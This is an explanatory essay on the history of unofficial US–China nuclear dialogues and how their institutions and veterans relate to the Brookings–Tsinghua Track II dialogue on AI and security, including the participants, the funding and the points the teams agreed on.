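# How nuclear dialogue institutions and veterans entered US–China talks on AI

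## Unofficial nuclear talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons since 1988. Since about 2018, some of the same organisations and people have also taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries on artificial intelligence (AI). These people developed their contacts and habits in the nuclear meetings, which also left them with old disagreements.

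Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and bring together scholars, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials or military officers, usually in a private capacity, so that nothing they say commits anyone. Santoro (2022) warns in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that people define these terms differently. David Santoro heads Pacific Forum, the Honolulu research institute that for many years ran the main series of nuclear meetings on the American side.

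Nearly all nuclear talks between the United States and China have been unofficial. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, negotiated officially, and their scientists also met separately. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) lists several official attempts at US–China talks that failed. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to open a high-level nuclear dialogue, but Chinese officials were then reluctant to hold it. In 2006 Presidents Bush and Hu agreed again, which led to a single seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. A dispute over an American arms sale to Taiwan prevented the follow-up. By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for an answer to its own invitation. China also published very little about its arsenal, so American officials had few ways other than the unofficial meetings to learn how Chinese strategists thought.

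### The scientists' exchange

The oldest unofficial channel is between scientists. In the 1980s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences held private arms control discussions with Soviet scientists. Its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, was also advising the Chinese government on a particle collider, and on a visit to Beijing in May 1988 he proposed the same arrangement with China. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) reconstructs the episode partly from Panofsky's diary. Panofsky met about 30 people, including several who had designed China's bombs, while an American student took notes. The group asked who funded his committee (private foundations, he said) and whether its advice influenced the US government (he could not be certain). He explained that, under the rules used with the Soviets, the two sides issued no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but the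 committee fully briefed the US government.

The decision lay with Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's weapons programme, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who knew both men, arranged a lunch. In October 1988 Panofsky returned with a delegation for a two-day meeting with six Chinese experts. One of them, the weapons designer Hu Side, recalled years later that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Chinese team reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

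"Unofficial" meant different things on the two sides. The Americans had private money and could criticise their own government's doctrine, as Panofsky did. The members of the Chinese counterpart group, which Zhu chaired from 1991, were all government employees. This made them less free but put them closer to decision-makers.

Panofsky believed the exchange probably helped persuade China to stop insisting on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering work, and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Wang thinks it may have helped with that treaty and with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, but adds that the effect is hard to gauge because Chinese archives are closed. Familiarity with arms control did not always lead Chinese experts to advise restraint. When the United States proposed a comprehensive test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government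 to hurry through a series of tests before a ban could stop them.

The exchange went on for decades and produced, among other things, the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008). The National Academies also list a second set of dialogues, with Chinese military institutes, on cyber security and crisis management.

### The Track 1.5 series of 2004 to 2019

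A larger series of talks grew out of an informal roundtable that Bates Gill, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, convened in Beijing in 2002. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" each other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on 22 meetings over 15 years.

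*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) gives the fullest account of how the dialogue worked. Gill's centre ran the first rounds, and Pacific Forum then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. The Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a think tank affiliated with the Chinese military, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is affiliated with the foreign ministry. Rounds alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. The Hawaii rounds were less formal, and both delegations arrived jet-lagged. In Beijing the Americans had access to senior people, and CFISS took them to see generals and diplomats.

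The first Beijing round, in April 2004, had 29 participants, and at the height of the series a Beijing round drew about 80. The American participants included officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy and retired four-star commanders. The Chinese participants included staff officers, weapons scientists, arms control ambassadors and academics. Officers of the Chinese missile force, now called the Rocket Force, did not attend the early rounds. They began attending in the late 2000s, when they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they sat at the table and presented papers.

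Organisers opened each round by reminding participants that they were speaking privately and that nobody should quote them by name. Experts read papers and took questions. Later years added smaller breakout groups and tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis. The Chinese side at first vetoed crisis escalation as a topic, but it became easier to discuss once the exercises involved invented countries, or India and Pakistan. American officials influenced the talks from outside. The organisers consulted them beforehand on timing, substance and messages, and briefed them afterwards.

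Santoro divides the history of the talks into stages. In the first few rounds, the discussion followed whatever was in the news, and Chinese participants delivered prepared talking points about American hegemony, missile defence and arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides then discovered that they were using the same words to mean different things. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so an American who spoke of strengthening deterrence sounded like they were making a threat. The participants put the issues aside and spent much of the first four or five years defining terms.

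After that, the discussions became more substantive, and Chinese delegates began to contradict one another in front of the Americans. Roberts recalls that in 2008 they described a high-level review in Beijing of whether China should keep, abandon or attach conditions to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Party leaders had kept the promise and chosen to improve China's forces rather than greatly enlarge them. American participants could hardly have learned this from published sources. But Santoro writes that even in the good years, the two sides mostly explained their positions and seldom tried to narrow the gap between them.

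The first sign of decline was a sharp fall in the seniority of Chinese participants from 2018. The Chinese side did not host the Beijing rounds due in 2018 and 2019, and no Rocket Force officers attended the 2019 round in Hawaii. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency decided in 2019 to stop funding the talks and formally ended the series in March 2020. Falling attendance was one reason. American officials were also frustrated that China still refused official talks, and had threatened for years to end the unofficial ones over it. They also thought they were learning less from each meeting.

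Chinese participants explain the end of the talks differently. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, contributed a chapter to the volume that Roberts edited; she was by then on the academic committee of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She points to American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department, visa problems and the harassment of Chinese delegates at American airports. By her account, the series thrived from 2009 until the Trump administration took office in 2017. Roberts dates the first signs of trouble to 2009. By then the group had compiled a long list of misperceptions, and Chinese leaders seemed to have no interest in clearing them up officially. The Chinese were equally disappointed that American policy had not changed. Both accounts can be partly right, since worsening relations plainly brought the talks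 to an end. But politics after 2017 cannot explain the main disagreements, which all existed while relations were still good.

### The standing disagreements

At least four disputes came up at meeting after meeting in the nuclear talks, with little or no movement on either side. The two sides also disagreed over vocabulary, but they nearly settled that dispute.

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and its delegates pressed the United States to adopt the same no-first-use policy. The Americans answered that nobody can verify such a promise, and that making it would alarm Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. Yao reports that the Americans stopped questioning whether the Chinese pledge was genuine but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Some Chinese delegates also said that it might not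 hold if a conventional attack were destroying China's nuclear forces.

Missile defence divided the two sides just as deeply. American delegates insisted that US defences were meant to stop North Korean missiles. The Chinese replied that they planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with their remaining missiles, which would be so few that even a limited defence might stop them. They therefore asked the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country can always strike back at the other. American delegates conceded that this was already a fact but said that no president could announce it. The Chinese complaint is now about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes Chinese participants raising it at a Track II meeting in July 2025.

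The Americans complained that China was less transparent than the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese delegates argued that a small arsenal depends on secrecy to survive and that the stronger country should open up first. Pacific Forum (2018) reported after one of the later rounds that they took the same view of arms control, which they considered a matter for Washington and Moscow.

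The participants disagreed about the meaning of "strategic stability". Most American experts use it to mean a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first or enter an arms race. Chinese experts used it for the whole relationship, including whether the United States would make room for a rising China. Some of them became more open to the narrower meaning in the later rounds, at about the time the Trump administration stopped using the phrase.

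The most important dispute was over China's reluctance to begin official talks, because the American sponsors saw the unofficial series as a path to them. Chinese delegates said that they did not want nuclear weapons to define the relationship, that official talks would become a way to press China for disclosure, and that the arsenals were too unequal. They said the time for official talks would come "when the conditions are ripe", but did not name the conditions. Later they argued that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 series was going so well.

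### What the talks achieved

Santoro asks whether the meetings moved the two countries towards official dialogue or were only talking shops, and calls the question "unanswered and most certainly unanswerable". Santoro helped organise the series and had reason to claim more for it, so the admission is more credible. Participants had connections to decision-makers, but no one can show that they changed a decision-maker's mind.

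Roberts, a former Pentagon official who attended most of the meetings, is more positive and judges the series a success that exceeded expectations. But the gains he lists are mostly knowledge, shared vocabulary and a circle of people who could work together. His disappointments include the failure to start official talks and to agree on what the risks to stability were.

He also gives the two pieces of evidence that come closest to testing whether the talks influenced policy. By the later rounds the Chinese experts appeared to be unanimous that Beijing should accept the American invitation to official talks, but the Party rejected their advice. The US government, for its part, did not adapt its policy to what the American delegates had learned about Chinese fears of missile defence. The talks may still have had quieter effects. Chinese participants told a review workshop in 2020 that their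 leaders benefited from having people at hand who could explain American moves, and that the Americans' hopes for official talks had got in the way of this existing benefit.

### Shanghai, March 2024

The two governments' arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, calls it the first such meeting in nearly five years, and it produced no specific result. Four months later, the unofficial nuclear dialogue resumed with two days of Track II talks in a Shanghai hotel. Reuters reported the details in June 2024, in an article that Dawn reprinted as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024).

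Santoro organised the American delegation of about half a dozen people. The Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said they were convinced that China could win by conventional means, that its no-first-use policy still stood, and that it did not seek parity with the United States. They would not discuss the specifics of China's nuclear build-up. At the time, the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The assurances were hard to reconcile with the build-up the Americans could see, and the Chinese delegates offered no way to verify them.

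*China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) adds the Chinese delegation's view. Hu Side, who had sat across from Panofsky in 1988, led a team of 17. The Chinese insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars, which the Americans initially opposed. One Chinese veteran of the series said afterwards that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone.

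Senior officials received summaries of the delegates' opinions, and in July 2024 China put off any further official talks. Kulacki thinks it highly likely that the summaries contributed to this decision, even though the American sponsors had set up the unofficial talks to open official ones. He has no direct evidence of a link, and *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

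Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing and a council member of CACDA, published his impressions of the Shanghai meeting in a Chinese magazine that September. Thomas presents them in English in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu's main worry is that points the two sides had settled before the pandemic were coming back into dispute. American scholars used to say that their country could live with mutual vulnerability, even if it would never declare this. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said instead that the United States could tolerate retaliation by a few Chinese warheads, but not by dozens or hundreds.

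Liu argues that a larger Chinese force would add to stability because it would make an American first strike less tempting without making a Chinese one more likely. Liu concludes that Americans who object to it must want to keep the option of nuclear coercion. That does not quite follow, because Americans with no wish to strike first could still object. Roberts records an American fear that Chinese leaders who felt sure the United States was deterred would take more risks in a conventional crisis.

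The delegates in Shanghai also disagreed about how AI, hypersonic weapons, and space and cyber capabilities would affect strategic stability, though they agreed that such technologies could speed up a crisis and make it harder to manage. Yao lists AI among the subjects of the earlier dialogue series, but Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor writing in the same volume, recalled that AI and most other new technologies had received "little or no attention".

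## Tsinghua's security centre and Brookings

Tsinghua University opened CISS on 7 November 2018, the year senior Chinese participants began to stay away from the Track 1.5 nuclear talks. The centre studies international strategy and security in general, and its staff began working on AI almost at once. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it also does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

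Its first leader was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, a conference biography from March 2019, lists her as director, while China-US Focus' *Fu Ying* lists her as founding chair. In March 2019 she was also vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, while leading the centre that would run the Chinese side of an unofficial dialogue. By 2023 the think-tank directory On Think Tanks listed Da Wei as leader. He studies US–China relations and, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*, worked for more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Liu Chong also works.

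Neither leader is a nuclear specialist. The centre is connected to the nuclear talks through its advisers and outside fellows. CISS lists an eleven-member committee of senior scholars that includes Yao Yunzhu, the retired general who looked back on the nuclear series in Roberts's volume, and Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at CFISS, which co-hosted that series. Li Bin, a physicist who has long worked on nuclear arms control, is a non-resident fellow.

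### How the AI dialogue began

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the first approach. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, described it in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI governance at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum and invited experts from abroad. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could start a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019.

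In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) credit the project to Fu and to John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation in Australia helps fund the dialogue, traces it to a conversation with a senior leader about an AI arms race. The accounts are compatible, since such a project needs a host, a partner and a donor.

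Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue while at Brookings, gave his reasons in the same webinar. The AlphaGo program had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in both capitals had begun to talk of an arms race. The two governments trusted each other little and hardly spoke about AI. Meserole feared that each would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, without knowing what the other intended. He thought AI was very unlike nuclear technology in most ways, but he hoped that rules on AI might spread as the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had, starting as understandings between two leading powers and then reaching other countries.

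### Was there a link to the end of the nuclear series?

By the time the Track 1.5 nuclear talks formally ended in March 2020, the AI dialogue had met twice, in Beijing and in Munich. Given the timing, one might suppose that the AI dialogue replaced the nuclear talks.

None of the founders says that the AI dialogue grew out of the Track 1.5 nuclear series. Meserole and Xiao both explain the dialogue's origins at some length without mentioning the series. The two had different hosts on both the US and Chinese sides, and different funding. The AI dialogue's first rounds dealt with AI in weapons generally and did not continue the nuclear agenda.

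Some people do connect the two. Li Bin led the Chinese team at the second AI round, in February 2020, and one of its members was Li Chijiang, the secretary-general of CACDA, which had been a Chinese partner in the nuclear series. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) names both. Li Chijiang was also scheduled to speak at the opening of a nuclear seminar in Shenzhen, a week before the first AI round. The draft agenda, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *PIIC Beijing Seminar on International Security* (2019), lists as co-hosts the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese programme that Li Bin used to run. Lora Saalman, an American researcher, spoke there about AI's effect on nuclear risk, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*.

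CISS probably recruited some Chinese nuclear experts who were already interested in AI when it needed a team. This would explain the overlap in people without anyone having planned a handover. The Chinese side hosted an AI round in Beijing in October 2019, when it was no longer hosting nuclear rounds. Whatever was keeping Chinese officials from the nuclear talks therefore did not prevent every unofficial conversation with Americans about weapons.

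### Money, venues and official observers

Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Pentagon, by contrast, paid for the Track 1.5 nuclear series. An American official disappointed with the AI talks therefore cannot end them by cutting government funding, but the talks do depend on their donors. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who heads the American delegation, said in 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo.

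Brookings describes the venues as neutral countries, which is true of the in-person meetings after the first round in Beijing. The teams have since met in Munich, Milan, Bali, Venice and Dubai, and online during the pandemic. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. That is about right as an average, though they held only three rounds in 2022 and 2023 combined. Attendance grew from more than 20 people at the fifth round in October 2021 to more than 40 at the fourteenth, held in Munich in February 2026.

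Both institutions call the dialogue Track II, but it is less distant from government than that term implies, as the nuclear talks were. Xiao and Zhu say they invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. If serving officials attended, those rounds were closer to Track 1.5. Some of the experts also work for military institutions. Zhu Qichao, who became the Chinese project lead, is at the National University of Defense Technology, and Jackie Kerr, who moderated a session in Bali, is at the US National Defense University.

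### What the teams say they agree on

The teams kept their discussions confidential for the first 14 months. Then the two leaders published a pair of essays. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe four subjects:

- whether some targets or places should be off limits to weapons that use AI
- how to keep the use of such weapons proportionate and under human oversight
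- whether to restrict the data that developers use to train them, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data
- what part the two countries should play in making international rules

According to Allen, both teams affirmed that the use of AI weapons should comply with international law, in particular the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause disproportionate harm. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking. Allen adds some shared worries, chiefly that AI systems fail in unexpected ways and act so fast that a conflict could escalate before anyone stops it.

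These are modest agreements. The first applies existing law to a new kind of weapon, the second depends on what "appropriate" means, and the third is an agreement to hold more meetings. Allen stresses that they reflect the experts' views, not necessarily their governments'.

In her essay, Fu argues against waiting for a total ban on autonomous weapons, because she thinks countries will not agree on one and militaries will adopt AI anyway. But she wants countries to prohibit decision-support systems that take no account of responsibility or risk. The Chinese team also proposed sorting weapons into five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that each level could have its own requirements for human control. Neither the prohibition nor the five levels are among Allen's three points. CISS (2020) reported general agreement in the third round that the two countries should build a mechanism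 for managing crises that involve AI.

By April 2024 Brookings had added that the teams had reached a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made their human-control pledge seven months later. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), published in the same month as the Brookings article, also sets out what the experts had agreed but does not include this point. The public evidence that the experts agreed on it before their presidents did comes from the American side. The Chinese team may have shared the view but preferred not to publish it before its government had spoken.

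The two teams have also acknowledged limits. Xiao and Zhu report that they could not settle the difference between an autonomous system and an intelligent one, and they regard this as a sign of how hard AI arms control will be. The teams have compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms. The experts explored confidence-building measures, such as notifications that make each side's behaviour easier to predict, but found that falling trust and the technological rivalry made these less likely. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the dialogue's war games, described an imbalance in the 2025 webinar that veterans of the nuclear talks would recognise. She said the United States had published its policies on military AI and the Americans were still waiting for China to do the same.

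In the public record, the AI teams agree much more than the nuclear experts did. This may be partly because of who gave the accounts. The standing disputes of the nuclear series are well known because participants such as Santoro and Roberts described them candidly after it ended. Almost everything public about the Brookings dialogue comes from its organisers, who still have another round to arrange and may be less open about disagreements.

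### From weapons to loss of control

The early rounds focused on military uses of AI. At the fifth, in October 2021, the experts worked through five imaginary crises in which autonomous systems escalated a conflict. The agenda began to change after ChatGPT appeared. At the eighth round, in Milan in September 2023, the scenarios included drone swarms and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to CISS (2023), Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, chaired the session. In June 2024 he spoke in Bali about the prospects of AI companies in the two countries.

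The first session of the eleventh round, in Venice in October 2024, covered the "catastrophic risks of advanced AI" (CISS 2024), and the second covered disinformation. In Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks. That November in Dubai, they discussed how to sort risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. They also played out a scenario in which terrorists or other non-state groups used AI. CISS (2026) lists a similar agenda for the fourteenth round, plus biological security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

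Cyber attacks and biological weapons have since become the main subjects. Ryan Hass, who has led the American project team, and David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discuss both in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass thinks the most pressing issue is AI that makes it easier to attack power grids and other vital systems. Edelman says that Chinese experts, among others, have raised the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Xiao chooses the same two subjects in the June 2026 report. She is concerned that when two governments distrust each other, one may mistake an accident for a deliberate cyber attack, which resembles a concern about nuclear weapons.

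The subjects have widened partly because AI systems can do far more than they could in 2019, which has increased the risks that the experts discuss. The new subjects are also easier to talk about. In 2024, Xiao and Zhu expected the two countries to agree more easily on the governance of AI in society than on its military uses. Neither government wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon, and they can discuss how to prevent this without either military revealing anything. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace, made a similar point in the 2025 webinar, saying that talks on cyberspace had broken down into accusations because nobody could verify who had done what, whereas nobody wants AI to get out of control.

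The widening has also brought out a new disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across most tasks. The Americans have tended to take AGI more seriously as a near-term prospect, and Hass remarked in the webinar that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical. Lu said he did not believe the current technology would lead to it. Dong Ting, another member of the Chinese team, described a difference of approach, with Chinese companies concentrating on useful applications and many Chinese experts doubting that language models were the only route to AGI. Xiao added that the question was fiercely debated in China as well. By 2026 Lu was writing about AGI as a strategic matter on which the two states had taken different paths, so the gap may be narrowing. The gap still matters for the dialogue because experts who think such systems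 are far off have less reason to bargain over losing control of them.

The teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons in Dubai, building on the presidents' pledge, and returned to the subject in Munich. In the June 2026 report, Dong complains that disinformation has barely entered US–China discussions of AI, even though it had its own session in Venice.

### Who sat at the table

Li Bin has the strongest nuclear record of anyone known to have joined the Brookings dialogue. He directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, and in 1996 he joined China's delegation to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty negotiations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Li Bin*. He also contributed to Roberts's volume on the nuclear series. He led the Chinese team at the Brookings dialogue's second round and at its third,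 in October 2020.

He did not lead it for long. At the fifth round, a year later, CISS named Zhu Qichao, the defence technology expert, as the Chinese project lead. Li Bin is not among the 17 team members CISS named in April 2024, but this does not prove that he had left, because CISS said that "a few important team members" did not want to be identified.

Wu Riqiang, another Tsinghua scholar who works on nuclear strategy, is on the 2024 list and is therefore a member of the team, but he does not appear in the published accounts of individual rounds. Xiao says the Chinese side keeps a pool of more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend each round. In July 2026 Wu helped introduce a session on international governance at a CISS seminar on military AI in Beijing. The session also considered how Track II talks can support official ones (CISS 2026).

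Liu Chong, who wrote about the March 2024 nuclear meeting in Shanghai, is the most direct link between current nuclear and AI talks. He was on the Chinese AI team by April, and in June he was one of the main speakers in Bali on the official AI talks that the two governments had just begun, according to CISS (2024).

Nothing identifies any of the Americans as a participant in the Track 1.5 nuclear series. Allen was a military commander who retired as a four-star officer. Retired officers of that rank did attend the series, but that is not enough to count him as a veteran of it. Hass is a China specialist who worked in government on Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Edelman runs a project on technology and national security at MIT and spent years in a United Nations expert group on cyber security. Meserole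 directed the AI programme at Brookings and now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

Kahl did not take part in arms control talks, but he draws on their lessons in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by two American and two Chinese members of the dialogue. He cites research showing that countries find it hard to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike. He argues that AI poses this problem in two ways. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks from the outside like one that does not. Inspectors would need so much access that either side might fear spying. Kahl therefore suggests steps that need less verification, such as notice of exercises involving AI and a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3, the systems that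 carry nuclear warnings and orders.

The June 2026 report has five Chinese authors, who show the same pattern. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Qi Haotian work on general international security, while Lu Chuanying and Dong Ting specialise in technology policy. All five were on the 2024 team list, and none has a known record in the nuclear talks. But Dong uses the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 as a model for handling fake videos in a crisis, and Qi draws on no-first-use, the pledge not to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

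The organisers' publications name 33 people who took part in the dialogue or belonged to one of its teams. The table sorts them by their known careers and leaves out donors. It lists someone as a nuclear-dialogue veteran only if there is evidence of a role in earlier or parallel nuclear talks.

| Background | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-dialogue veteran | Li Bin, Li Chijiang, Liu Chong | None |
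| General security or China specialist | Fu Ying, Da Wei, Xiao Qian, Chen Qi, Sun Chenghao, Qi Haotian, Zhu Rongsheng, Li Qiang, Xu Weidi, Zhang Ling | John Allen, Ryan Hass, Colin Kahl, Melanie Sisson |
| Technology specialist | Zhu Qichao, Lu Chuanying, Dong Ting, Li Ruishen, Liu Wei, Bai Qianqian, Hao Yinghao | David Edelman, Chris Meserole, Jacquelyn Schneider, Michael Sellitto, Jackie Kerr |
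| Not placed | Wu Riqiang, Xu Yuan, Zheng Lefeng, Zhang Ding | None |

That makes three veterans, 14 generalists, 12 technology specialists and four people who can't be classified from the evidence. Wu is in the last group because he clearly has nuclear expertise, but his part in nuclear dialogues is unclear. The other three have job titles too vague to identify their fields. Some placements are debatable. Schneider, for instance, could count as a security scholar. Most of the technology specialists study policy, and only Liu Wei, Bai Qianqian and Hao Yinghao, all on the Chinese team in 2020, held engineering or laboratory posts.

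The count of three is a minimum. The gaps are larger on the American side. CISS has published team lists, but most of the American names come from notices that list only speakers and moderators. More than 40 people attended the latest round, so a good number must be missing, and some of them could be nuclear veterans. Two retired Chinese colonels in the table, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, taught or did research at China's National Defense University and may also have attended nuclear talks.

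Even if the true number were twice as high, veterans would still be a minority. The institutions in this dialogue were also new to the work. CISS did not exist for most of the years that the Track 1.5 nuclear series ran, and Brookings did not run the series. The clearest continuity is in a few Chinese experts, and it was strongest at the beginning, when one of them led the team.

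## Chinese arms control bodies and their American partners

CACDA, one of the two Chinese partners in the Track 1.5 nuclear series, published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* in July 2019, three months before the first round of the Brookings dialogue. The association wrote the paper for a workshop that the United Nations disarmament office held with two American institutes, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center. CACDA calls itself non-governmental but is affiliated with the foreign ministry.

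### What CACDA argued in 2019

CACDA divides the military uses of AI into two groups: improving existing weapons, and making decisions or helping commanders make them. It regards speed as one of AI's biggest advantages, and cites a simulated air battle in 2016 that a software pilot won because it could react 250 times faster than a human brain. CACDA argues that people already have to rely on machines to fight other machines in cyberspace and electronic warfare. The same may be true of war in general once hypersonic weapons and drone swarms arrive.

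CACDA also says that human soldiers still make the final decisions, and that the hardest part of designing human–machine teams is making sure people can take over at any time. It does not explain how people could take over when the fighting is too fast for them to follow.

CACDA thought an agreement to limit algorithms, like those Washington and Moscow had reached on nuclear weapons, was unlikely while relations between the major powers were so poor. It also repeated a common comparison between AI and electricity, which no country could be banned from using. It suggested more modest steps, such as defining autonomous weapons, working out how the laws of war apply to them, and encouraging self-restraint and confidence-building measures. Much of its legal discussion consisted of open questions, such as whether a commander should have to activate a machine because it responds faster than a person,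 and who is to blame when an AI weapon breaks the law.

CACDA mentions nuclear weapons only in passing and does not raise the old disputes over no-first-use and missile defence. It relies heavily on Fu Ying, then the head of CISS, including her advice to discuss only AI technologies that already exist. The organisation carried over from nuclear dialogue, but its arguments came mostly from people writing about AI.

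### AI in the foreign ministry

The Department of Arms Control at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles AI as one of its regular subjects. AI is one of eight subject headings on its website, beside nuclear issues, non-proliferation, and outer space and missiles. The AI page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, lists seven documents. Only one, an April 2025 submission to the United Nations, has a title about military uses. The others include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and a plan for AI capacity-building, so the department's interest in AI seems to extend well beyond weapons.

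Arms control diplomats also speak for China on military AI abroad. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could upset strategic stability and lead to miscalculation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the department, led the Chinese delegation to an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said in a speech there that weapons must always remain under human control and urged countries to stop seeking absolute military advantage. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed its declaration, but neither China nor the United States did.

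The department probably first dealt with AI as a weapons issue. China takes part in the intergovernmental expert group that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms control treaty.

On 27 November 2025 the Chinese government published its first separate white paper on arms control in two decades. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005. The 1995 paper concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and conventional forces, and the 2005 paper added sections on missiles and an arms race in space. The 2025 paper has a chapter on "emerging fields", which covers outer space, cyberspace and the military uses of AI.

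China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the paper in English. In its passage on AI, the government says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons under human control. It wants every country to help write a framework of rules, with the United Nations at the centre. It objects to "deliberately created" barriers to technology. It also promises not to join an AI arms race, but says it will keep developing military AI to meet its defence needs. It does not explain how to distinguish an arms race from the development it considers necessary.

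The white paper's AI passage does not mention nuclear weapons or the human-control pledge, though an earlier chapter discusses nuclear weapons at length. Mokry expects China to be assertive in writing rules for the new fields and to resist any limit on its growing nuclear forces. Putting AI and nuclear weapons in the same department and the same white paper does not commit the government to handling them the same way.

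### Does the department explain who attends?

The department's role is a good explanation for why some arms control experts take part in AI talks. Foreigners who want to discuss military AI with Chinese diplomats will usually meet arms control officials, and CACDA is affiliated with the same ministry. The director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) went to Beijing in the summer of 2026 to discuss AI and security. UNIDIR (2026) reports that he met the ministry's disarmament department, CACDA's leaders and CISS, and that his institute visited two AI companies. The visit is only weak evidence for this explanation, because a disarmament institute would probably have met the department and CACDA whatever the subject.

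AsiaOne points out that the United States has no single arms control office for AI and divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. If where a government places AI work affects who attends unofficial talks, the Chinese side should include more nuclear veterans than the American side. All the nuclear veterans among the known members of the Brookings dialogue are Chinese, which fits this expectation, but the American list is far from complete.

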